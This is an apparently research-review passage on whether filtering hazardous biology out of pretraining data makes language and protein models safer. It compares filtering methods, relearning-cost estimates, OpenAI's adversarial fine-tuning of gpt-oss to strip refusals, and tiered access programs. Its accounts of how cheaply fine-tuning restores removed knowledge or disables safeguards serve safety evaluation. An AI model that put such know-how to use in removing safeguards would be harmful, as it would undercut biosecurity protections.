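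DETER's lead over token filtering is smaller on medical questions than on medical papers. In models with 521 million weights, once the loss on medical papers had recovered, medical questions were still about equally hard under both methods (+2.32 for DETER and +2.34 for token filtering). DETER had needed almost nine times as much medical text as token filtering to reach that point. With longer fine-tuning, the two methods' results on medical questions converged at both of the larger model sizes. The evidence that DETER slows the relearning of medical prose is therefore stronger than the evidence that it protects against the relearning of medical knowledge better than token filtering does.

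Glarou and Jaggi's study is also a partial check on Rathi and Radford's, and it found a smaller advantage for token filtering. Token removal withstood about twice as much fine-tuning as document filtering, compared with about nine times as much in Rathi and Radford's experiments. Glarou and Jaggi used smaller models, a different training algorithm and their own filter settings, any of which could account for the difference.

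### Benign loss, label errors and scale

Nobody has tested all three methods together. Glarou and Jaggi compared DETER with token filtering and left SGTM to future work. In their largest models, token filtering harmed biology clearly more than DETER did. The two harmed it about equally at 521 million weights, and DETER harmed it more at 113 million. But the researchers weakened DETER and strengthened the token filter at the largest size, so the reversal may reflect those settings more than model size. SGTM's 38% penalty on neighboring subjects comes from a different test and can't be compared directly with these results.

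Label errors affect the methods very differently. When Rathi and Radford added errors to the labels, even a few made token filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, and large models still learn most benign subjects from the remaining text, though less well. SGTM is designed to handle unwanted text that the classifier misses, and it does this better than the other methods, but it has no advantage over filtering when the classifier finds all the unwanted text.

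DETER is the most exposed to the opposite error, in which a harmless document gets into the set used for suppression. The model then trains against that document, which is worse than merely not learning from it. Glarou and Jaggi therefore used a strict threshold for that set. On test data, 94% of the documents above the threshold were medical, but only about half of all medical documents scored above it. The study did not vary the quality of the classifier.

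All three papers report that their method works better in larger models, but the largest model in any of them has only 1.8 billion weights. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses, or from examples in a prompt. Shilov and colleagues share this worry, citing research on poisoned training data in which the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. They infer that larger models will need more accurate filters.

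### From medicine to a narrow hazard

Medicine is a much larger target than any weapon-related subject. It accounted for nearly a fifth of the documents in Rathi and Radford's data, and Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that even their 3.7% is probably more than a real hazard would make up. Removing a whole field takes away its vocabulary, basic concepts and advanced knowledge together. A filter for hazardous virology is supposed to leave the vocabulary and basic concepts, which make the removed knowledge easier for a model to relearn.

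The stand-in experiments also test an easier boundary than the one a biosecurity filter would need. Both teams that removed medicine counted virology and immunology as part of it, so their models lost subjects that a careful biosecurity filter would have to divide. The experiments show that a developer can remove medicine and keep most of biology, but not that anyone can remove the hazardous part of virology and keep the part a vaccine maker needs. Token-filtered models had difficulty separating neurology from infectious disease, which suggests that refusal training would face the same problem.

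Narrow hazardous knowledge could be easier to remove than general medical knowledge in one respect, because specialist facts appear in few documents, while no filter will catch every mention of fevers and hospitals in ordinary writing. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviors. That finding doesn't show how well filtering would work on specialist knowledge of a pathogen, which is narrow but is knowledge rather than a behavior. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities closely intertwined with useful ones.

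*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* tests filtering on a narrower target within biology, the proteins of viruses. It compares models of up to 3 billion weights trained with and without these proteins. As the unfiltered models grew, they became better at predicting the effects of mutations in both viral and other proteins. The filtered models made 99% of this gain on other proteins but only 36% of it on viral ones. Filtering can therefore be quite selective within biology, at least for models that learn from sequences instead of prose.

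However, one family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, and predictions for some other families hardly got worse. Average performance on a broad subject can therefore fall even when a filter has barely affected the part that matters. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins also restored the lost performance, and cost about $80 in computing for the largest model. Larger models needed a larger share of their original training to recover, whereas Rathi and Radford's larger models needed a smaller share, so trends from one kind of model may not apply to another.

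Researchers can also test ideas from the stand-in experiments on models that know enough to score well on WMDP. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach behind SGTM to already trained mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many parallel sub-networks, or experts. The method, REX, adds new experts, moves hazardous knowledge into them by further training and then deletes them. A light application of RMU removes some of the hazardous knowledge that remains.

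In one of the three models tested, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the WMDP biology score was 83.2% before treatment. REX lowered it to 32.4%, and RMU alone to 44.1%. After further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary text, the score was 42.8% with REX and 78.3% with RMU. Deleting the experts changed the MMLU score by less than three points. The WMDP results are better evidence about real hazards than any result on medicine, but they do not show what would happen if someone fine-tuned the published model. In REX, the developer does the further training with the hazardous experts still attached and deletes them afterward, so new hazardous knowledge can collect in experts that the public never receives.

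## Whether the cost of relearning is a sound measure

Researchers rank safeguards by how much fine-tuning it takes to undo them, measured in steps, tokens, computing power or dollars. DETER's 20-fold advantage over document filtering is a ratio of two such measurements. Casper and colleagues give the variety of units as one reason tampering tests are hard to compare. A common unit would help, but researchers still wouldn't know how close one team's attempt came to the least fine-tuning needed.

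### What one attempt can prove

Suppose a team spends $500 to restore a model's lost knowledge. Someone with a better method might do it for $50, so the team has shown only that recovery costs no more than $500. With C for what the team spent and C* for the lowest cost at which anyone could succeed,

C* ≤ C

A developer who wants to publish a model needs a lower bound on C*, which experiments of this kind can't provide. A failed attempt sets neither an upper nor a lower bound. It shows only that one procedure, with one set of texts, had not worked by the time the researchers stopped. Still, if skilled people made many varied attempts and all of them failed, that would be good evidence that recovery is hard.

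*Deep Ignorance* reports an attempt to restore hazardous knowledge to filtered models by training them on 305 million tokens. The attempt failed, since the models' hazard scores were still below the unfiltered model's at the end. O'Brien and colleagues think other kinds of tampering would probably recover more of the knowledge.

Two later works estimate the cost of that attempt. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute and others, puts it at about $50. O'Brien and colleagues reported roughly 17 hours on two processors, which the study takes as the total for all four of their runs. It therefore allows ten processor-hours for one full run, at $5 an hour. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, gives about $200 without showing its arithmetic.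 The essay may have priced the whole experiment, since all four runs would cost about $170 at the same rate. Both estimates are for an attempt that fell short. Succeeding by the same method would have cost more, though a better method might have cost less.

Before reporting results, two teams (Glarou and Jaggi; Rathi and Radford) searched separately for the training settings that brought each model's loss back down fastest. This makes comparisons between methods fairer, because a fixed procedure might suit one model and not another. But both teams searched only among ways of fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues point out that other changes to a model can also weaken safeguards, and that researchers have yet to test tamper-resistant methods properly against those changes.

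### Why the published figures are so far apart

The table puts five results on one scale, using the rule of thumb that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token and a price of about $3.30 per 10¹⁸ operations, implied by the protein study. The third row is the weak filter from Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment.

| What the filter removed | Weights | Test of recovery | Fine-tuning text | Computing cost |
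|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.03 billion | Loss on medical papers | 0.10 million tokens | Under 1 cent |
| Medicine, with DETER | 1.03 billion | Loss on medical papers | 2.09 million tokens | About 4 cents |
| Biology | 0.25 billion | Loss on biology text | 85 million tokens | About 40 cents |
| Hazardous biology | 6.9 billion | WMDP biology questions | 305 million tokens, without full recovery | About $40 |
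| Viral proteins | 3 billion | Loss on viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion tokens | $47–79 |

Training on 100,000 tokens restored the first model's score, while 3,000 times as much text did not restore the fourth's. Model size alone is unlikely to explain the difference. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests of document filtering, the amount of text needed hardly changed with model size. It was 130,000 tokens for a model with 113 million weights and 100,000 for one with 1.03 billion.

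The tests of recovery differ more. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their layout, stock phrases and common terms, which takes little text. Glarou and Jaggi's target was also easy to reach. It was the unfiltered model's loss after pretraining on educational web pages, so the style of research papers was probably fairly unfamiliar to that model too. A filtered model trained on such papers can catch up partly by learning their style. At 521 million weights, for example, medical questions stayed hard after DETER and token filtering even once the loss on papers had recovered. The 0.10 million tokens restored the prediction score but probably not all the medical knowledge.

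One result from the protein study illustrates how much the choice of reference matters. The team fine-tuned its largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, then tested its predictions for viral ones. The fine-tuning closed 63% of the gap between this model and the unfiltered model, which had not been fine-tuned. But the same training improves the unfiltered model as well. When both models received it, the gap in correlation narrowed only from about 0.12 to 0.09, or by roughly a fifth. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem in their test of unlearning by giving the original model the same retraining.

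The number of tokens a model needs also depends on both how fast it relearns and how much it has to improve. The larger protein models improved more with each step of fine-tuning but needed more tokens, because they had to match unfiltered models of the same size, which performed better than the smaller unfiltered models. When the reference model is weak, any safeguard looks easy to undo because the model needs little improvement to match it.

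Expressing the text needed for relearning as a share of pretraining text can reverse the trend with model size. Glarou and Jaggi gave larger models more pretraining text. Between their smallest and largest models, the text needed to overcome the DETER safeguard rose about fivefold, from 0.39 million to 2.09 million tokens, but its share of the pretraining text fell by about 40%, from about 0.017% to 0.010%. The same effect may explain why the larger protein models needed a larger share to recover and Rathi and Radford's larger models needed a smaller one. Rathi and Radford also gave larger models more pretraining text, while every protein model got about 315 billion tokens.

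Steps are the least comparable unit across studies. A fine-tuning step in the protein study processed about eight times as many tokens as one in *Deep Ignorance*. *Deep Ignorance* also fine-tuned on the same papers twice, so its 305 million tokens contain only about 150 million tokens of distinct text, which is the amount someone would have to collect.

### Missing information does not guarantee slow relearning

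A developer could worry less about these counts if some measurable property of a finished model guaranteed that it would relearn slowly. In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues proved that the obvious candidate, the absence of mutual information between the weights and the removed fact, does not guarantee this. Deeb and Roger had defined removal as this absence, and a perfect filter would seem to achieve it.

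One of their examples is a model with a single weight, θ, which is also its answer to every question. The target fact, Y, is either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the right answer to every harmless example is 0. The loss is

½ × (θ − right answer)²

The weight starts at 0, and with a step size of 0.5, each training example moves it halfway to the right answer.

Suppose we now train the model on three examples, the target and two harmless ones. If the target comes last, the weight stays at 0 until then and ends at 0.5Y. If the target comes first, the weight moves to 0.5Y, and the harmless examples then pull it back to 0.25Y and 0.125Y. The weight has the same sign as Y in both cases, so both models contain the whole bit of information. Each step of fine-tuning on the target, with the same step size, halves the weight's remaining distance from Y and so divides the loss by four. The last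 column of the table adds a model trained on data from which a filter had removed the target.

| Fine-tuning steps | Target last | Target first | Target filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.383 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.096 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

Getting the loss down to 0.01 takes two steps if the target came last and three if it came first, although the model contains the same information either way. The filtered model contains no information about Y and also takes three steps, so it is no slower than a model that contains all of that information but had the target first.

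In another example, a model has no information about the right answers but recovers as fast as possible. It multiplies its input, which is +1 or −1, by a weight a, and the right answer always equals the input. When a is 0, the model always answers 0, which reveals nothing about the right answer. One training step of size 1 sets a to 1, and the model is then always right. It can learn the rule this quickly because it already has the one ingredient the rule needs. In a language model, general biology knowledge could be such an ingredient, because a filter leaves most of it in place and it may make the missing material easier to learn.

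One counterexample disproves a universal guarantee, but it does not show how quickly real filtered models relearn. Rosati and colleagues grant that both filtering and unlearning can slow relearning, and argue that a guarantee would also need limits on how the model can change during fine-tuning. Their measure of information for filtering is also narrow, because it covers only whether the weights depend on the particular documents the filter removed. A model could score zero and still have learned the subject from other texts.

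They also tested the effect of order in a language model with 160 million weights. They placed a block of training text on a harmless task at different points in a longer run, and the later the block came, the faster the model tended to relearn the task. They did not measure whether the information in the weights stayed the same, as it does in the one-weight example.

When the team compared equivalent forms of the *Deep Ignorance* models, the filtered model's advantage shrank or reversed. The comparison covers three runs of 293 updates each, about 3% of the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues used, so it doesn't show what happens in a longer attempt. The paper's introduction suggests that filtering may add little or no resistance, but its later discussion limits the conclusion to these runs and this amount of training, which is all the evidence supports. The comparison doesn't affect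 the earlier result with encyclopedia text, which concerns what the models had stored, not how fast they learn new material.

### The price for protein models

The protein study has an advantage over most work on biological models because it trained filtered and unfiltered models in pairs. Its models have between 8 million and 3 billion weights and learn by filling in hidden parts of protein sequences. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins, along with closely related proteins from other organisms.

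The filter was selective. It raised the loss on viral proteins at every model size, and by more in larger models, while the loss on non-viral proteins changed by at most 0.008. Predictions of the effects of mutations in viral proteins worsened significantly only in the two largest models. A much narrower filter, which removed 0.11% of the data instead of 4.8%, still had more than 60% of the effect on the loss in the model with 650 million weights.

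Fine-tuning the largest model on the removed families brought it level with its unfiltered counterpart after 12 to 20 hours on one high-end processor, at a cost of $47 to $79. These figures are ranges because the team checked the models only every 500 steps, and the two smallest had already recovered by the first check. The side effects were slight. At 650 million weights, the loss on non-viral proteins ended up 0.011 to 0.026 higher, while fine-tuning closed a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 on viral proteins. The team considers cheaper methods plausible, so the cost of roughly $80 is another upper bound. The trends with size are less certain because the team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

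*Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the AI Security Institute's summary of the work, calls filtering "not necessarily durable" and notes that developers have sometimes cited it to justify releasing weights openly. A recovery cost of $80 weakens that justification for models of this kind.

An earlier evaluation, BioRiskEval, had given a similar result for Evo 2, the genome model whose developers filtered many viruses out of its training data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, measured how well the version with 7 billion weights predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations and the severity of infection. After less than one processor-hour of fine-tuning, about $3 at the protein study's rate, the model predicted unseen viruses as well as it predicted harmless sequences from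 its pretraining data. The unseen viruses belonged to the same genus as those in the fine-tuning data. When the team left a whole genus out of that data, the model improved much less in one viral family and not noticeably in another.

For mutations, the team measured the correlation between the model's ranking and laboratory results, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Fine-tuning for 28.9 processor-hours, at a cost of about $116, raised the correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. Simple probes that read the original filtered model's activations, without changing its weights, also predicted the effects of mutations about as well as the unfiltered protein model did. The probes needed some laboratory measurements to learn from, but they show why the price of fine-tuning is only an upper bound on the cost of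 recovering the ability.

A model's score can recover after relearning and still be low. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe a correlation of around 0.2 as far too low for reliable misuse. There is also no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so BioRiskEval can't establish how much the filter reduced the model's performance.

The results for biological models may not carry over to models that learn from text. Most viral sequences are in public databases that record the organism each one came from, so the removed data is as easy to find again as it was to filter out. Hazardous prose has no such labels, and someone with expertise has to recognise it, which might make a text model harder than a protein model to restore by fine-tuning. But a text model might be easier to help by other means, because it can infer some missing facts from general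 science and use a paper that a user pastes in.

### Computing power or expert data

If computing is this cheap, the protection has to come from the scarcity of good fine-tuning text. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert work. They cite WMDP, on which Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000. Truly hazardous material should be harder to assemble than proxy material, because fewer people have the expertise.

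In their own experiments, the models learned more per token from WMDP's expert-chosen papers than from the documents their classifier picked. This offers some support, though those papers also overlap with the test's sources. The $200,000 is a weak guide to the cost of fine-tuning text, because it also paid for writing and reviewing thousands of questions.

The evidence suggests that access to data matters even for biological models, where the case against a data barrier is strongest because the missing data is largely public. When the protein team removed only some viral families, the damage stayed mostly within those families, so what the models learned from other viruses did little to replace the missing data. BioRiskEval found similarly weak transfer between genera, but also that data on one species can replace data on a close relative. Restricting access to data on a single species would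 therefore achieve little, but restricting it for a whole group of relatives might work, at least for data that isn't already public. The protein study concludes that controls on data or on the models themselves may be necessary.

For text, nobody knows how hard it is to obtain the data needed for relearning. Casper and colleagues, a group that includes O'Brien, write that thousands of fine-tuning steps may cost only tens of dollars, and that it is unclear how far the difficulty of obtaining data can make up for this. Developers can at least avoid making the data easier to obtain. O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents that their filter removed, and researchers have to apply for access to WMDP's biology forget set.

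Lack of expertise has also been an obstacle to fine-tuning biological models, but GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI coding assistants are reducing how much expertise is needed.

### How much resistance would be enough

The cost of training a comparable model from scratch limits what any safeguard can achieve, because nobody would pay more than that to remove one. The real limit is probably lower, since pretraining covers much material that an attacker doesn't need. The limit is also falling, according to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, which puts the cost of training Evo 2 at about $10 million. If only hardware improves, the cost of the same performance falls by a factor of 1.4 each year. If training methods also keep improving at their recent pace, it falls by a factor of about 4.2 each year, and a model like Evo 2 would cost less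 than $100,000 to train in about four years.

The essay therefore treats resistance as a way to buy time for other defenses, and works out what it would take to keep the cost of recovery above $10,000 for three years:

cost needed today = $10,000 × 1.4³ ≈ $27,000

cost needed today = $10,000 × 4.2³ ≈ $741,000

Even the smaller sum is more than 100 times the $200 that the essay takes as the current record. Larger models could close the gap if the cost of recovery grows fast enough with size. The essay assumes a power law,

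C = C₀ × (N / N₀)^k

where C₀ is the cost for a model with N₀ weights, and C is the cost for one with N weights. A doubling in size doubles the cost if k is 1 and quadruples it if k is 2. Starting from $200 at 7 billion weights, the formula gives the values of k that would be enough.

| Size of model | Costs fall 1.4-fold a year | Costs fall 4.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights | 2.1 | 3.6 |
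| 700 billion weights | 1.1 | 1.8 |

The essay's author knew of no published measurements of k, but two of the studies in this section allow rough estimates. The computing needed to restore the protein models rose between 32-fold and 83-fold from 150 million to 3 billion weights, which puts k between about 1.2 and 1.5. Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, which ran from 113 million to 1.03 billion weights, give a k of about 0.9 for document filtering and 1.8 for DETER. Filtering alone would miss the target at 70 billion weights on any of these estimates, but it might succeed at 700 billion if costs fall slowly. These projections go far beyond the data, which come from models of at most 3 billion weights, and O'Brien and colleagues measured only one size.

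The $10,000 threshold is debatable. The essay points out that such a sum may not deter someone who can pay for laboratory work and for turning the result into a weapon. The threshold also counts only the cost of computing. If O'Brien and colleagues are right that good text costs tens of thousands of dollars, data alone would meet the threshold for a newcomer starting from nothing.

The cost of relearning also depends on what counts as recovery. Most of these studies stop retraining when the treated model matches an unfiltered one, but the unfiltered model may be too weak to help anyone cause harm. It would be more useful to measure the cost of reaching a dangerous level of ability, but for biological models, according to the protein study, no benchmark yet links test scores to real harm.

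A budget per attacker is also a sound measure only if each attacker pays separately. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that some share modified models specifically for harmful uses. Once one person has paid for the training text and computing and published the modified model, everyone else can download it for free. The essay adds that a resistant model protects little if another developer releases an equally capable one without the safeguard.

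## What developers have published about their own models

The developers of leading models have published little about how they filter pretraining data. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google (in its report on the open-weight Gemma 3 models) had all mentioned filtering harmful content out of this data. None had precisely described what they filtered, how, how much they removed or how they checked the result.

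### What the documents disclose

OpenAI has published the fullest account, covering gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. In documentation quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI says it filtered the models' pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for its closed model GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reports that the company also cut several biology-related datasets by about half.

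OpenAI disclosed more than other developers had, but not the figures needed to compare its filter with the one in *Deep Ignorance*. In 2026, Casper and colleagues still complained that model cards, the documents developers publish alongside their models, often omit how much data a filter removed and how much computing power it used.

Anthropic's public description of how it filters training data has barely changed. In the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic wrote that it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification. Anthropic (2026) uses the same phrase in its summaries of Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which came out in September and October 2026. Deduplication removes repeated copies of a text, and classification could mean sorting documents by quality, language or hazard. Readers can't tell from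 this description whether Anthropic removed any chemistry or biology. The company has been much more open about research models, such as those in the 2025 filtering experiment by Chen and colleagues.

The same summaries do contain indirect evidence that whatever Anthropic removed from the training text was not enough for it to treat even Haiku 5.5, its fastest small model, as lacking the knowledge to give dangerous help. The company treats all three models as having reached its CB-1 threshold, which covers models that could give real help to a person with only basic technical training who wanted to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It relies on automated filters to block attempts to get such help.

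A researcher interviewed by Fortune said that companies avoid revealing details of pretraining for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright. Those are understandable reasons for not publishing a list of sources, but weaker reasons for withholding the share of text that a hazard filter removed or the model's test scores with and without the filter.

### How OpenAI estimated the worst case

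Anyone can train away an open-weight model's refusals, so before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Its researchers altered copies of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and never released them. One copy almost never refused unsafe requests but kept its general abilities. They trained another to be as capable as possible in biology. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, thousands of times the cost of the fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance*, who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

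OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions that its biology tests were meant to answer. The first is whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability, OpenAI's term for a model that can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second is whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models can do.

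For the first question, the researchers compared their biology version with a copy of o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. For the second, they compared it with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table gives the results on OpenAI's own four tests.

| Test | What it measures | Expert baseline | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
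|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on obscure practical knowledge | 80% | One point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in protocols that are not online | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Lower | Significantly higher |

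The fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline on the long written answers but scored below it at finding errors in protocols, even after extra training for that skill. Part of its improvement came from no longer refusing. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the written answers because it refused to answer.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average across these tests, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and about three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's analysis.

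OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High capability level even after this fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues found that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. Both findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

The comparison is biased in both directions. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the three rival models or give them the same tools, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add. Their finding that gpt-oss adds little is therefore fairly reliable. Their estimate of what an attacker could do with gpt-oss itself is less reliable. They concede that their training material was small and incomplete and their software tools simple, so a determined attacker might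 get more out of the model. They also did not try to restore the material that the pretraining filter had removed.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in judging a release by how much it adds to existing models. If developers accept any open-weight model that scores no more than four points above the best one available, five releases in a row could raise the best score by 20 points without any failing the test. They therefore want developers to consider the absolute level of risk too. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. A year later, Anthropic was treating its small closed model, Haiku 5.5, as having reached a similar threshold.

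### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI had several outside groups review the method before release, including METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and considered six highly urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17. METR lists eight as adopted in its table and considers one more partly addressed.

METR's review improved the study. After METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overestimated performance and reran all the models. But METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review. METR says this did not alter its conclusions, though it removed a reference to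 an earlier draft of the study at OpenAI's request.

OpenAI only partly met METR's recommendation to define High with clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds", but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

This gap affects the main conclusion because the study uses o3 as its point of comparison. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. Outsiders can check that the fine-tuned gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how far o3 was below the High threshold. OpenAI had begun treating a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as High a few weeks before the gpt-oss release. METR was also not asked to consider better-funded actors, such as a biology company that might retrain the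 model extensively for its own purposes and then publish the result.

### Whether filtering works in the largest models

The negative result on filtering attributed to OpenAI comes from a short passage in the same paper. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar scores on general science and mathematics. OpenAI had halved the biology data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, so the researchers expected o4-mini to be better at biology. They trained both models not to refuse, tested them, and found that gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

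But the known difference in the biology data was the halving, and the paper does not say whether o4-mini's training text went through the same hazard filters. If it did, both models would have lost the same hazardous documents, and comparing them could not show the effect of that loss.

Halving the data is also a weak way to remove knowledge. If a developer deletes half of all documents at random, a fact that appears in twelve of them has a chance of disappearing of only

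0.5¹² = 1 / 4,096

A filter that finds all twelve documents containing a fact removes that fact from the data. If only two documents contain the fact, deleting a random half of the data removes both a quarter of the time.

The two models were also not a matched pair like those in *Deep Ignorance*. They came from different training runs, so o4-mini could have been weaker at biology for some unrelated reason, which would have hidden any benefit from the halving. Casper and colleagues cite the result as an example of ineffective filtering and infer that success may depend on how filtering is implemented. The evidence supports that inference, but it does not show that a thorough filter would fail in a model of this size.

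Anthropic's doubts about filtering are less well documented. An employee who works on its safeguards against misuse reportedly wrote on X that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had a relatively small effect on what its models could do. The employee predicted that a filter broad enough to work would probably have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists, and also expected filtering to matter less as models get better at doing their own research. The post included no scores, model sizes or description of the filters, so it is hard to compare with published experiments.

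The reported finding does not necessarily contradict the experiment by Chen and colleagues, where a narrow filter lowered the hazard score by about three percentage points. That drop was a third of the model's small margin above guessing, so it could reasonably be called either a success or a small effect.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A developer that wants one version for a vetted biosecurity laboratory and another for the public has to train each one separately. The article acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

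The case for optimism comes from trends in smaller models. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering became more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters. In the research described in Anthropic's article, the gap between having knowledge of a subject and lacking it also widened with model size, up to 5 billion parameters. The larger gpt-oss model has around 120 billion, so the case depends on both trends continuing far beyond the sizes tested.

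Casper and colleagues partly reconcile the findings. They read the research so far as suggesting that filtering has a lasting effect when it removes whole fields of science or engineering, but not when it removes niche topics. *Deep Ignorance* had a narrow target, but its strong filter removed more than 8% of the documents, many of them harmless, so it may have worked like a broad filter. A company that filters more precisely to keep ordinary biology might get a weaker effect.

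A matched pair of large models would be far more informative than either company's result. The developer would have to publish both models' scores on hazardous knowledge and on neighboring subjects such as ordinary virology, and then fine-tune both models.

### Fuller models for approved researchers

A broad filter or a strict classifier hinders virologists, toxicologists and drug developers most. Tiered access is meant to prevent this by giving approved researchers fuller access than the public. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". The program offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that have an agreement with OpenAI, after the company considers their biosafety and security controls.

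OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) describes a version of GPT-5.5 with additional training in the life sciences. OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon.

To get access to the model, an organization must show that it does legitimate research with a public benefit, has proper safety oversight and can keep the model secure. OpenAI also runs business checks on applicants outside government. Customers must limit use to authorized staff with a legitimate need and guard against misuse by insiders. OpenAI monitors use and can withdraw access, but this model lacks the automated system that blocks unsafe replies in real time on OpenAI's main models. If vetting fails and the model does not refuse a harmful request, OpenAI may discover the problem only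 after the user has the answer.

OpenAI did not specifically train GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology or the creation of biological threats, and the model scored below GPT-5.5 on a virology troubleshooting test, so it is not simply GPT-5.5 with missing hazardous knowledge restored. OpenAI classes both models as High in biology and chemistry. A virologist with access to GPT-Rosalind-5.5 gets fewer refusals and more help with general laboratory work, but not necessarily better help with virology.

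Anthropic varies access by user and by model. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with what Anthropic describes as more permissive safeguards for biology. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic considers highly capable in biology research, is available only to vetted organizations. Among the generally available models, Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards that also limit biology research with both good and harmful uses. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have narrower safeguards because Anthropic judges them either much less able to help develop new weapons or no more able than an earlier model with the same safeguards.

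Most of the evidence that tiered access works is about usefulness. On OpenAI's test of practical laboratory work, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. The test data are proprietary, which keeps the answers out of training sets but also prevents outsiders from repeating the comparison. The higher score does not measure how much research the access program has made possible or how many scientists it has left out. Small laboratories and independent researchers may struggle to meet the security and governance requirements.

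The system card describes procedures for preventing misuse but no test of them. It does not report how many applicants OpenAI turned away, how often its monitoring caught a problem or whether a malicious applicant could pass. A developer could test its screening by having a trusted team submit fictitious applications and counting how many pass. Such a test would not cover genuine scientists who later misuse the model.

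These schemes also leave hazardous knowledge in the models the public uses, with refusals and classifiers restricting access to it. Roland and colleagues consider separate models with different abilities the gold standard, but prohibitively expensive. Their method, GRAM, is meant to avoid that expense by using removable modules. When the model trains on virology, it can draw on its general knowledge, but only the virology module changes.

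In one experiment, the researchers made separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language. Since each of the four can be on or off, one training run yields

2⁴ = 16 configurations

Training a separately filtered model for every combination would take 16 runs. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as effectively as leaving text on that subject out of training, and it did not harm general performance. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text. They did not test whether a scientist could do useful work with the full version or whether a novice could do harm with the reduced one.

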